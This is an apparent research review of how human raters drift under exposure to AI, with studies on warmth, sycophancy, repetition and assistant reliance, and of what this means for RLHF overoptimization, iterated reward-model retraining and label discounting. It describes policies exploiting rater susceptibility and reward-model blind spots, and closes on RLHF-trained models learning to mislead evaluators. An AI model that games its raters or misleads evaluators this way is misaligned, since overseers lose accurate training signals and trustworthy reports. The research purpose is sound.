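*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a warm manner keeps its appeal. The researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal, by multiplying the vector by a factor λ between −1 and 1.

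They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. For four weeks, participants talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday and rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100. Half discussed emotional topics and half discussed UK policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey a month later.

Warmth worked much like an exploit. It made the model more engaging but no more helpful, and a month of it had no detectable effect on participants' mental health or social lives. In automated tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The table shows the difference in points between the warm versions (λ above 0) and the cold ones (λ below 0).

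| Measure | Average lead of warm versions | Change in the lead over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 | fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | none detected |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | shrank |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 | grew |

The warm versions' lead in engagement ratings shrank by 62%, but this may not mean that raters recovered. About half of the drop came from people with a cold version, who liked it more over time. Each participant also used only one version, so they may have judged each conversation against what they were used to. If they had seen a warm reply beside a cold one in the final week, they might have preferred the warm one as often as at the start.

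Kirk and colleagues found that attachment to the model grew while engagement with it faded. For each person, they estimated one trend in liking the model and another in wanting it, and they measured wanting by sadness at the end of each week. Both trends rose for 45.2% of participants and fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the model more without wanting it more, and 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less.

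Warm versions made this last pattern more common, raising it from roughly 21% to 25% of people. The number needed to harm was 23, so one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The number was 11 when comparing people who had emotional conversations with a warm version to people who discussed policy with a cold one.

The label "harm" overstates the evidence. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one. Sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. To test behaviour, Kirk and colleagues let people spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. After a month, 44% did, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation. But people did not say goodbye significantly more often to warm versions than to cold ones.

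Warmth lost much of its effect on how engaging people found the model, had no effect on how helpful they found it, and had a growing effect on how sad they were to stop. The same people can therefore have a falling w on one signal and a rising w on another, which fits neither simple recovery nor simple entrenchment of ratings. The reward for warmth would shrink for a developer who trained on ratings, but it might grow for one who trained on return visits. Kirk and colleagues measured only people's stated intention to seek AI companionship, however, which warm versions raised by 5.8 points.

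Ratings peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and dropped when the model was very warm. In the one-exploit model, approval keeps rising with the exploit, so it overstates how far entrenchment could go with an exploit like warmth.

In another experiment, in 2024, 89 adults used an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, on social and emotional topics. Their attachment rose, but their self-reported dependence didn't. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 people from that experiment a year later, including some from its comparison group. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI had more trouble controlling their use, mainly if they turned to it to manage their feelings. This shows who is at risk, but not that exposure caused the problem.

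### Three weeks of agreement

Flattery is closer to what a preference labeller might reward by mistake. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. Three of the studies examined what support people want from AI and how a single conversation affects them. The longest study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Participants either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or were in a group with no assigned model.

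The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the other two throughout, but its helpfulness ratings did not rise over time. The only rating that rose was how understood participants felt, which increased for both the sycophantic and neutral versions, and more steeply for the sycophantic one. This steady preference for flattery is close to the constant w that the frozen laws assume.

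Participants in the sycophantic group showed a smaller gap than the neutral group between their willingness to ask the model for advice and their willingness to ask friends and family. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and it appeared early instead of building up. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. The study found no effect on intellectual humility.

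In the study of user choice, participants' preference for the sycophantic model did not depend on the topic or on the order in which they tried the models. But the participants were new, so their choices measure only how susceptible people are at first. To find out whether exposure makes people more susceptible, researchers would need to offer the same people the same choice before and after weeks of use.

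### Familiarity without personalization

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a model that remembers its users is more likely to win them over. In the study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations, another's used answers from a long intake survey, and the control group's had no personal information.

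In all three groups, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session. Participants also felt closer to it and grew more willing to take its advice, but their ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change. Personalization mostly didn't affect these increases, so Akbulut and colleagues attribute them to repeated exposure. They can't fully confirm this with their design, because every group talked to a chatbot each day and discussed a new topic each time.

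Usefulness ratings rose by more than half a point between the first and fifth sessions. A general rise in approval like this means the raters have become more lenient, which affects only absolute ratings.

Akbulut and colleagues measured acceptance of bad suggestions directly. After the last session, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. The personalized groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group. This null result is useful evidence about personalization, but participants took the test only once, so it can't show whether five days of exposure had made anyone more accepting.

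### Absorbing a model's bias

The studies so far measure feelings about a model. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measures people's own judgment. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but an initial group of 50 people called 53% of all the sets sad. An image classifier trained on their answers called 65% of new sets sad.

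A new group first judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more, and each time they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. Their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's answer for that set, rose from 50.7% sad in the first block to 61.4% in the last, about three quarters of the way from their own baseline to the classifier's bias. People who saw other humans' answers instead did not become more biased.

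This decline in accuracy carried over to sets on which participants had not yet seen the classifier's answer. The closest parallel is a rater who sees an AI tool's verdict on every response. Suppose raters start at w = 1, the tool's susceptibility is 2, and the raters absorb three quarters of the difference. Their w rises to 1.75, and the peak in the one-exploit model falls from 1.00 to 0.33. This calculation applies a result about faces to written answers, so it shows only what such an effect could do.

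Ordinary labelling is less similar, because a labeller compares two responses without seeing a verdict on them. Exposure also does not always do harm, since Glickman and Sharot found that working with an accurate AI improved people's judgments. Practice alone reduced bias too, as the initial group called 56.7% of the sets sad in the first block and 51.9% in the later ones.

### When obvious errors become rare

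Optimization usually removes the errors that raters can see. An experiment by Levari and colleagues shows how this might change the raters' standards. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes the experiment, in which people judged whether single dots on a range from blue to purple were blue. When blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

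This predicts that raters who look for errors will grow harsher. Suppose the severity of visible flaws follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and raters flag the worse half of the starting policy's responses. Optimization then lowers the average severity by one standard deviation. By their original standard, raters would flag 16% of responses. If their threshold has dropped by half a standard deviation, they flag 31%, which hides nearly half of the improvement. A developer who plotted the share of unflagged responses could mistake the raters' growing harshness for overoptimization.

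A lower threshold is another change in leniency, so it doesn't affect pairwise comparisons. Raters' susceptibility changes only if the wider category comes to include an exploit. Raters who no longer see glaring overconfidence might start to object to mild overconfidence, which would lower w or even make it negative. They would still accept an invented citation that looks real. Levari's effect should therefore make raters stricter about visible flaws without changing how they treat hidden ones, which isn't entrenchment.

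The opposite happens when people get feedback or know that targets are rare. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, describes the classic low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more of the rare targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. One reason, from signal detection theory, is that a person trying to minimize mistakes should demand stronger evidence for something unlikely. The table applies this rule to a rater with a sensitivity of 2 on the theory's standard scale.

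| Share of responses with an error | Errors flagged | Sound responses flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| 10% | 46% | 2% | 44 points |
| 2% | 17% | 0% | 17 points |

The last column shows how much approval the policy loses, on average, by making an error. This penalty shrinks as errors become rarer, even though the rater can still tell good responses from bad ones as well as before. If a developer trains on such verdicts, an exploit that at first lost too much approval to be worthwhile may become worthwhile. Real raters may shift less than this ideal one. In pairwise comparisons, the damage would come from people giving up their search sooner, which is another part of the low-prevalence effect.

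Lyu and colleagues tested both predictions on images of blood cells. Twenty-five novices looked for blasts, abnormal cells that can indicate leukaemia. Blasts made up half of the images at first and then a fifth. With feedback, the novices became more reluctant to call a cell a blast once blasts were rare. Medical professionals did the same, but less strongly. Without feedback, neither group showed much of this reluctance. The 12 novices who did the feedback trials first showed no sign of widening the category when they later worked without feedback.

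Those 12 novices were also slow to adjust when blasts became common again. Half of the images in their 120 trials without feedback showed blasts, but they were as reluctant to report blasts at the end as at the beginning. Raters who have learned that a model seldom makes mistakes could be just as slow to notice a new exploit. Feedback taught the Czech readers to recognize machine text, but it can also teach raters that errors are too rare to be worth suspecting.

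Category widening occurs less reliably than the low-prevalence effect. Lyu and colleagues cite three studies of face matching without feedback. One found a shift towards widening, one found a small shift and one found none. Widening seems to be strongest when no clear standard exists, as with shades of blue, so raters who judge tone may be more prone to it than raters who check code.

### Claims that keep coming back

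An optimized policy concentrates on responses that score well, so raters may see the same claims and phrases many times. Repetition makes claims seem truer. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) had people read statements, then rate the truth of a mixture of old and new ones immediately, a day, a week or a month later. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14, and the effect appeared at all four intervals. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) repeated statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth increased with the number of repetitions.

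Repetition can make a claim seem truer. The usual explanation is that people process familiar claims more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. Prior knowledge doesn't fully protect them. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect for claims that contradict people's own views.

These experiments come closest to measuring approval of bad responses. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, repetition raised the perceived accuracy of false statements by 4.4 points and of true ones by 3.2, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. The effect was small compared with the gap of about 33 points between participants' ratings of true and false statements. Repetition could still determine which of two responses a rater prefers when they otherwise seem equally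 good.

In the one-exploit model, familiarity would act as a self-reinforcing exploit. Raters approve of a familiar claim, training makes the policy repeat it, and the claim becomes more familiar. This lowers quality only when the repeated claim is false or out of place, because familiarity also raises approval of true claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* explains that experiments typically use statements whose truth people are unlikely to know. Raters who look facts up should therefore be less affected. Repetition can also help raters recognize machine text, as it did for the experts who identified it by the words it overuses.

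### Raters who work with an assistant

Raters who use an AI assistant may catch more errors with it but get worse at catching them alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did arithmetic or reading comprehension with an assistant for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They did better with its help, but without it they did worse than people who had never had it, and they gave up more often. A rater who gave up checking long answers would act like the tired rater who skims.

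*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap in logic puzzles. In a final phase without AI, people who had earlier asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, and those who had not solved 3.86. This is weaker evidence because people chose whether to ask, and those who did may already have been less skilled.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) is more relevant to raters. Participants judged news content with an assistant's help. The assistant improved their judgments at the time, but they relied on it more and more, and their unaided detection of fake content got worse. Their recognition of real content stayed the same. This suggests that they became worse at telling the two apart rather than merely more trusting, since more trusting participants should also have accepted more real content.

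The danger lies in errors that the assistant misses. Suppose it flags 80 of every 100 errors, and a rater working alone catches half. If the two fail independently, 10 errors get through. If the rater's own detection rate falls to a quarter, 15 get through. That is still far fewer than the 50 that a skilled rater would miss without the assistant, so average accuracy would look excellent. But the assistant misses all 15, and optimization favours whatever raters still approve.

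The model with two exploits shows how this could cancel the assistant's benefit. The assistant catches most instances of one exploit and none of the other. Both exploits have a harm of c = 0.25, and the policy is at d = 2. All the susceptibilities are invented.

| | w for the exploit it catches | w for the exploit it misses | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
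| Assistant, skills intact | 0.25 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Assistant, skills in decline | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.16 |

With these numbers, the assistant stops helping once the raters' susceptibility to the exploit that the assistant misses reaches 1.39. We don't know whether real raters would lose that much skill, because none of these experiments followed people who label preferences. The loss may also depend on how the assistant works. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 weakened high-school students' later unaided work in mathematics, but a version designed as a tutor did less damage.

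A developer who tests raters only while they have the assistant would overlook the decline. In the logic puzzles, people did better with AI than they later did alone. Raters would need occasional tests without it, and those tests should include errors the assistant is known to miss.

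## Retraining reward models on labels from changing raters

Changes in the raters can affect training again when a developer replaces a frozen reward model with one trained on new labels. In each round of iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF), the current policy produces pairs of responses, raters compare them, and the developer trains a new reward model on the comparisons and optimizes the policy against it. The next round starts with responses from the new policy. The developer retrains the reward model because they want it to be accurate on the responses that the policy now produces. How much retraining helps depends on whether the raters still apply the same standard.

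### What extra rounds should add

Gao and colleagues did not run this procedure, but they worked out what their reinforcement-learning law implies for it. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so k rounds add up to

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain from k rounds is larger than the gain from a single round by βd log k. Retraining recovers part of the loss linked to β, but none of the loss linked to α, such as optimization wasted on noise. With natural logarithms, α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a gain of 3.09, almost exactly the peak of the single-round curve. Four rounds give 7.25 at the same distance.

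The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. If they change, each round contributes its own values, and the total becomes

R(d) = d(ᾱ − β̄ log(d/k)),

where ᾱ and β̄ are averages over the rounds. The table uses this version for four rounds at d = 10, starting from α = 1 and β = 0.3. The changes are invented.

| Change from round to round | Average α | Average β | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
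| None | 1.00 | 0.30 | 7.25 |
| β falls by 30% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 8.26 |
| β grows by 30% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 5.75 |
| β grows by 30% and α falls by 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 4.25 |

If raters became easier to exploit, the result would look something like the last row, because in the one-exploit model greater susceptibility raises β and lowers α. Four rounds still beat one in that row. If α stayed constant, β would have to grow by about two thirds per round to erase the advantage. Under this formula, then, a developer has a reason to retrain even when the raters are getting worse, provided they don't get worse too fast.

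Gao and colleagues also assume that distances add up across rounds. In their runs, the square root of the KL divergence grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, which fits a policy that keeps moving in one direction. But if raters learn to reject an exploit, the next round moves the policy partly back. In the one-exploit model, four steps of 2.5 at right angles to one another end at a distance of 5 instead of 10. A developer who measures only the final distance would underestimate how much optimization took place.

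The formula can't hold for very many rounds, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance per round. When each round covers a distance of less than 1, for instance, the logarithm of d/k is negative, so the formula implies that a larger β improves quality. In the example, this happens with more than ten rounds. The same flaw gives the single-round law an infinite slope at the start.

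### A proxy catching up with a fixed labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds. A frozen 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most set-ups with eight random seeds and one with four.

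Overoptimization shrank from round to round. With the first proxy, the gold score collapsed once KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and it ended below the starting policy's. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive with the fourth-round proxies, even at high KL divergence. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every set-up.

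Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels from earlier rounds. Pooling all the labels worked best, and it helped most between 50 and 200 nats. Training on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data came second, slightly ahead of training only on the newest labels.

Pooling also gave the proxy more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the last round instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Their models were different, so the threshold may not apply here, but much of the benefit of pooling probably came from the amount of data. Pooling had a small advantage when the datasets were the same size, which is a better test of whether old labels are useful in themselves.

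The researchers also tried combining the reward models instead of the labels, by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. None of these methods clearly beat using the latest reward model when the proxies had 70 million parameters. With larger proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest one both came close to pooling the labels by the fourth round.

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. By then its outputs had become less varied, so further training had less variety to learn from. Starting from a blend of the latest policy and the policy it had been trained from gave steady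 improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

This result complicates the k-round formula, which assumes that each round continues from the previous policy. In the experiment, continuing was the worst choice. However, the experiment tested the formula only imperfectly, because Wolf and colleagues trained for the full length in every round instead of dividing one distance into shorter steps. A policy that stopped before its peak in each round would have had less damage to undo.

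The gold labeller never changed during the experiment, so the oldest labels were as correct as the newest. The experiment shows a proxy catching up with a fixed labeller, but not what happens when the labeller also changes. With human raters, a shrinking gap between proxy and labeller would be just as consistent with the raters becoming easier to exploit.

### When retraining reinforces errors

Even with a fixed labeller, retraining the reward model may not be enough to prevent overoptimization. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this retraining as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. The policy's responses determine the reward model's next training data, but ordinary training ignores this influence and assumes the current reward model won't change. They argue that the policy then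 exploits the reward model's blind spots, and that retraining on the resulting responses can reinforce the same errors. They call this alignment collapse.

Even correct labels can reinforce an error. In experiments with small networks, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Such a model can't be right everywhere, so training it on a narrow set of responses can improve its fit there and leave it wrong elsewhere.

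The theory by Gauthier and colleagues doesn't contradict the improvement that Wolf and colleagues found, because it describes a reward model trained only on responses from the current policy. The best set-up in Wolf and colleagues' experiment pooled labels from all rounds and restarted the policy, and both choices give the reward model a wider range of responses to learn from.

The proposed remedy is to make the policy anticipate its effect on the reward model. The full objective adds a second term to the current reward, measuring how producing a response would change the policy's rewards after retraining. If the reward model overrates an answer and the policy produces it often, retraining on the new labels will lower that answer's score, so a policy that looks ahead has less reason to produce it. Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of this term as a penalty. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B,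 a small open language model, they report better-aligned responses than with standard iterated RLHF.

The correction works because the labels reflect true quality. With human raters, it would make the reward model match their approval, but would not bring that approval closer to true quality. If exposure to an exploit made raters like it more, a policy that also anticipated its effect on them could gain reward by exposing them to it. Looking ahead would then tend to entrench the exploit instead of preventing collapse.

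### Giving old labels less weight

If preferences drift, pooling mixes verdicts that reflect different standards. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, deal with this through non-stationary direct preference optimization, a method they first released in 2024. They start from a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, which keeps the usual formula but lets each response's reward change with time. The aim is to learn the rewards at the present time T. The method fits them to all the labels but multiplies each label's contribution to the loss by a discount:

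loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log P(recorded choice under the rewards at T).

Here t is the time step of the label and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A label from the latest time step counts fully, a label from one step earlier counts γ times as much, and so on. With γ close to 1, the loss is nearly the ordinary one. Son and colleagues use this loss to train the policy without a separate reward model, but it can also train a reward model.

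Their theory splits the error into a learning error, caused by limited data, and a tracking error, caused by drift. A smaller γ reduces the tracking error but increases the learning error. Their recommended γ depends on a limit on the total drift, within which preferences may move gradually or all at once. The developer has to know this limit in advance, but nobody has published one for raters.

Son and colleagues used artificial drift in their experiments. In one, they divided 10,000 comparisons among 100 time steps, labeled the early ones with one reward model and the later ones with another, and tested whether Llama 2 learned the later preferences. When the switch came at step 81, only a fifth of the labels reflected the new preferences. Discounting older labels with γ = 0.95 gives that fifth about 65% of the total weight. When the two reward models disagreed on nearly every pair, ordinary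 training mostly learned the old preferences. Across the experiments with sudden switches, discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points.

The result was similar in another experiment, where the labels shifted gradually from American survey answers to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and around 55% with ordinary training. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend, made little difference.

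When there was no drift, discounting did about as well as treating all labels equally. This reduces the conflict with Wolf and colleagues, who found that old labels help, because mildly discounting labels in a large dataset loses far less information than discarding three quarters of a small one. But Son and colleagues measured only how accurately the trained model predicted the new preferences. They did not optimize a policy progressively further against that model, so their experiments don't show whether discounting delays overoptimization.

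### Stale labels and fewer labels

An example with invented numbers shows why both results can be right. A developer has four rounds of 1,000 labels each and wants to estimate the raters' current susceptibility, w. An estimate from one round has a standard error of 0.10. The developer can pool all the labels, halve a label's weight for each round of age, or use only the newest round.

Unequal weights reduce the effective number of labels, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Halving the weight each round leaves 2,647 effective labels out of 4,000. The last three columns give the typical error in the estimate of w for different amounts of drift per round, combining chance error with the bias from old labels.

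| Weighting | Effective labels | No drift | Drift of 0.05 | Drift of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Halve each round | 2,647 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Newest round only | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without drift, as in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, pooling all the labels is best. With moderate drift, discounting older labels is best, and with strong drift the developer should keep only the newest ones. More labels per round would strengthen the case for relying on the newest ones, because more data reduces chance error but not the bias from drift.

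Son and colleagues also tested a sliding window, which drops labels older than a cutoff. In their synthetic experiment, it ended up about as accurate as discounting when the window matched the period since preferences had settled, but training took longer and the results were more sensitive to the choice of cutoff. Discounting worked well for γ from 0.5 to 0.97, which helps a developer who doesn't know how fast the raters are changing.

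### Outdated taste or memory of past exploits

Giving older labels less weight assumes that the reward model should follow the newest ones. Son and colleagues make this choice explicitly, since their target is the preferences held at time T. It may be the wrong choice if the target is true quality, because raters can change for the worse.

The next table compares two teams in the one-exploit model that each labelled four equal rounds. Halfway through, one team grew warier, so w fell from 1 to 0.5, while the other lost its experienced raters, so w rose from 0.5 to 1. Each entry is the peak gain in true quality that a reward model trained on the team's labels would allow, assuming the harm c is 0.25 and there are enough labels that chance error is negligible.

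| Weighting | Raters grew warier | Wary raters left |
|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Halve each round | 2.78 | 1.23 |
| Newest round only | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Old labels are outdated for the team that grew warier, but for the team that lost its wary raters, they reflect resistance that the current raters lack, and discounting them loses it. The label dates are the same in both cases, so a developer can't choose a good γ from them alone.

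Real people's changes of mind are also hard to classify. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

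Models fitted to each person's choices in each session also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This suggests that some people's way of deciding had shifted, and that their changed answers were not just noise around a stable view. If they were just noise, old labels would be as good as new ones. Among participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, a model trained on their choices also became less accurate over time.

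Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to consider fewer factors, while others changed in ways that looked random. Someone who considers fewer factors may have worked out what matters, or may have stopped making the effort. If they stopped making the effort, their earliest labels are the most careful, and discounting older labels would favour the worst data. The study involved moral choices, not ratings of model responses, and nobody was optimizing against the participants. Its drift rates are therefore weak evidence about preference labellers, but changes in preference labellers' ratings are also hard to interpret.

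Old labels can also help because they cover responses that newer data may lack. Suppose early policies invented citations, raters rejected them, and later policies stopped. The newest data then contain hardly any invented citations. A reward model trained only on those data gets little training to score invented citations low, and the policy may start producing them again. Old labels are more relevant when each run restarts from the original policy, because the run again produces the kinds of responses that the earliest labels cover. This may help explain why Wolf and colleagues got slightly better results with a sample of labels from all rounds than with an equal number of new labels.

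A developer can keep the coverage of old data without the old raters' taste by having current raters relabel a selection of old pairs. The reward model then keeps learning about abandoned exploits, but from labels that reflect the current standard. For the team that lost its wary raters, though, the new labels would be worse than the old ones. Deciding which labels to use requires some check on true quality, such as looking up the citations.

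A developer can also weight labels by how relevant their responses are to the current policy, regardless of the labels' age. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses importance weighting, which gives more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce than the policy that wrote them was. Repeating this during training made the reward model more accurate on the current policy's responses and led to a higher final reward than standard PPO, without new labels. The method corrects for changes in the policy but assumes that the labels are still right. It also can't do much to improve the reward model on responses unlike any that raters have seen. If raters are changing as well, a developer could multiply the two weights, but this would reduce the effective number of labels even further.

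### Evaluators who keep changing the test

A moving standard is harder for a developer to learn, but it can also help an evaluator avoid being gamed. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a repeated game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer, who trains a model to score well. If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. When the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a private set, the developer does best by preparing for every task that might come up.

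But each round reveals some tasks, and the developer gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Suppose there are F tasks and the evaluator reveals k per round. After t rounds, the upper bound on the loss to society, as a share of its maximum, is kt/(kt + F). With 400 tasks and 8 revealed per round, this share is 17% after 10 rounds and 50% after 50. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this learning but makes the scores noisier, because their variance is roughly proportional to 1/k.

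The evaluator can counter the leak by correcting the test. In the model, the evaluator finds an area that the test neglects, for example through user complaints, and shifts a fraction ρ of the test towards it each round. What the developer has learned then goes out of date after about 1/ρ rounds, and the exploitable share settles near k/(ρF + k). With the same 400 tasks and k = 8, it settles at 17% for ρ = 0.1 and 9% for ρ = 0.2. An evaluator who corrects the test faster can therefore reveal more for the same exploitable share.

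Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used results from 48 AI systems to describe 400 tasks in terms of eight underlying skills. The evaluator initially knew of tasks covering only four of these skills. The loss grew over 200 rounds without correction, but with correction it rose and then declined. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

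No human raters took part, and the comparison with them is limited. The evaluator uses outside reports to correct the test towards what matters to society. Raters who drift also make a developer's old knowledge less useful, but their judgments won't necessarily improve. A team that grew fonder of confident answers would have changed its standards and become easier to exploit. To get the benefit that Truong and colleagues describe, a developer would have to update what raters look for when failures are discovered, for instance by adding a citation check after users report invented sources.

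Timing also matters. In the simulation, the loss peaked before correction caught up, so a developer who compared only the first few rounds would have concluded that updating the test had failed. A developer could make the same mistake with labels. If a new instruction to raters takes effect in round three and the developer pools all four rounds equally, half of the labels reflect the old instruction. Giving the older labels less weight makes sense in this case, because the developer knows when the standard changed and why the new one is better.

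## How to fit the curve when the raters change

In an ordinary training run, the policy can get worse over the same weeks that the raters change, so the run's records can't show which one made the curve bend. A separate experiment on saved responses can distinguish the two causes, and earlier measurements with human raters show what it needs.

### A human curve from 2020

Two years before Gao and colleagues published their laws, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported an overoptimization curve based on human judgments. The researchers trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts and varied the strength of the KL penalty, so some policies stayed close to the starting policy and others moved far away. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by the posts' authors.

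Light optimization made labellers prefer the model's summaries more often. With heavier optimization, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. Three of the policies trained against this reward model were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the starting policy, or d = 1.9, 3.1 and 4.4, and another was at about 250 nats, or d = 16. Stiennon and colleagues plotted the result but did not fit a formula to it.

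The raters changed during the project. The researchers hired new labellers, showed them where they disagreed with others, and dismissed the weakest performers. They recognized that labeller drift, a gradual shift in the labellers' criteria, might occur. To check for it, they used most batches to collect some comparisons between the reference summaries and summaries from the supervised baseline, the model before reinforcement learning. The labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant, within noise.

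A check like this detects only large shifts unless it includes many comparisons. With 400 comparisons per batch, two batches would have to differ by about 7 percentage points to stand out from chance.

### What ordinary anchors can't detect

Even a very precise version of this check could miss a change in susceptibility. The baseline summaries came from a model that had not yet learned to exploit the reward model, so they would rarely contain the exploits that optimization produces. Raters could come to like those exploits much more without judging the baseline summaries any differently.

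The Bradley–Terry formula shows the difference. Suppose that in one anchor pair, neither response contains an exploit and the first is worse by 0.4 points. In another pair, the first response is worse by 1 point but contains two more units of an exploit. The table gives the chance that a rater picks the first response in each pair.

| Susceptibility w | Pair without an exploit | Pair with an exploit |
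|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 88% |

The first pair detects changes in how consistent raters are or how much they care about quality. Only the second pair detects a change in w.

Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons that could have served as the second kind of anchor. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other labellers compare the edited versions with the originals. These labellers preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76.2% when it was shorter. The gap could mean that people like length, or that additions improved the summaries more than cuts did. If later raters compared the same pairs and the gap were larger, length would probably have gained influence, because the summaries would be the same.

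### False approvals before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to measure approval and true quality separately. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, a programming dataset, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

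The main measure was the false-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. It rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 percentage points on APPS. The abstract reports these increases as percentages, but the relative increases are much larger.

| Task and training reward | Before | After | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
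| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

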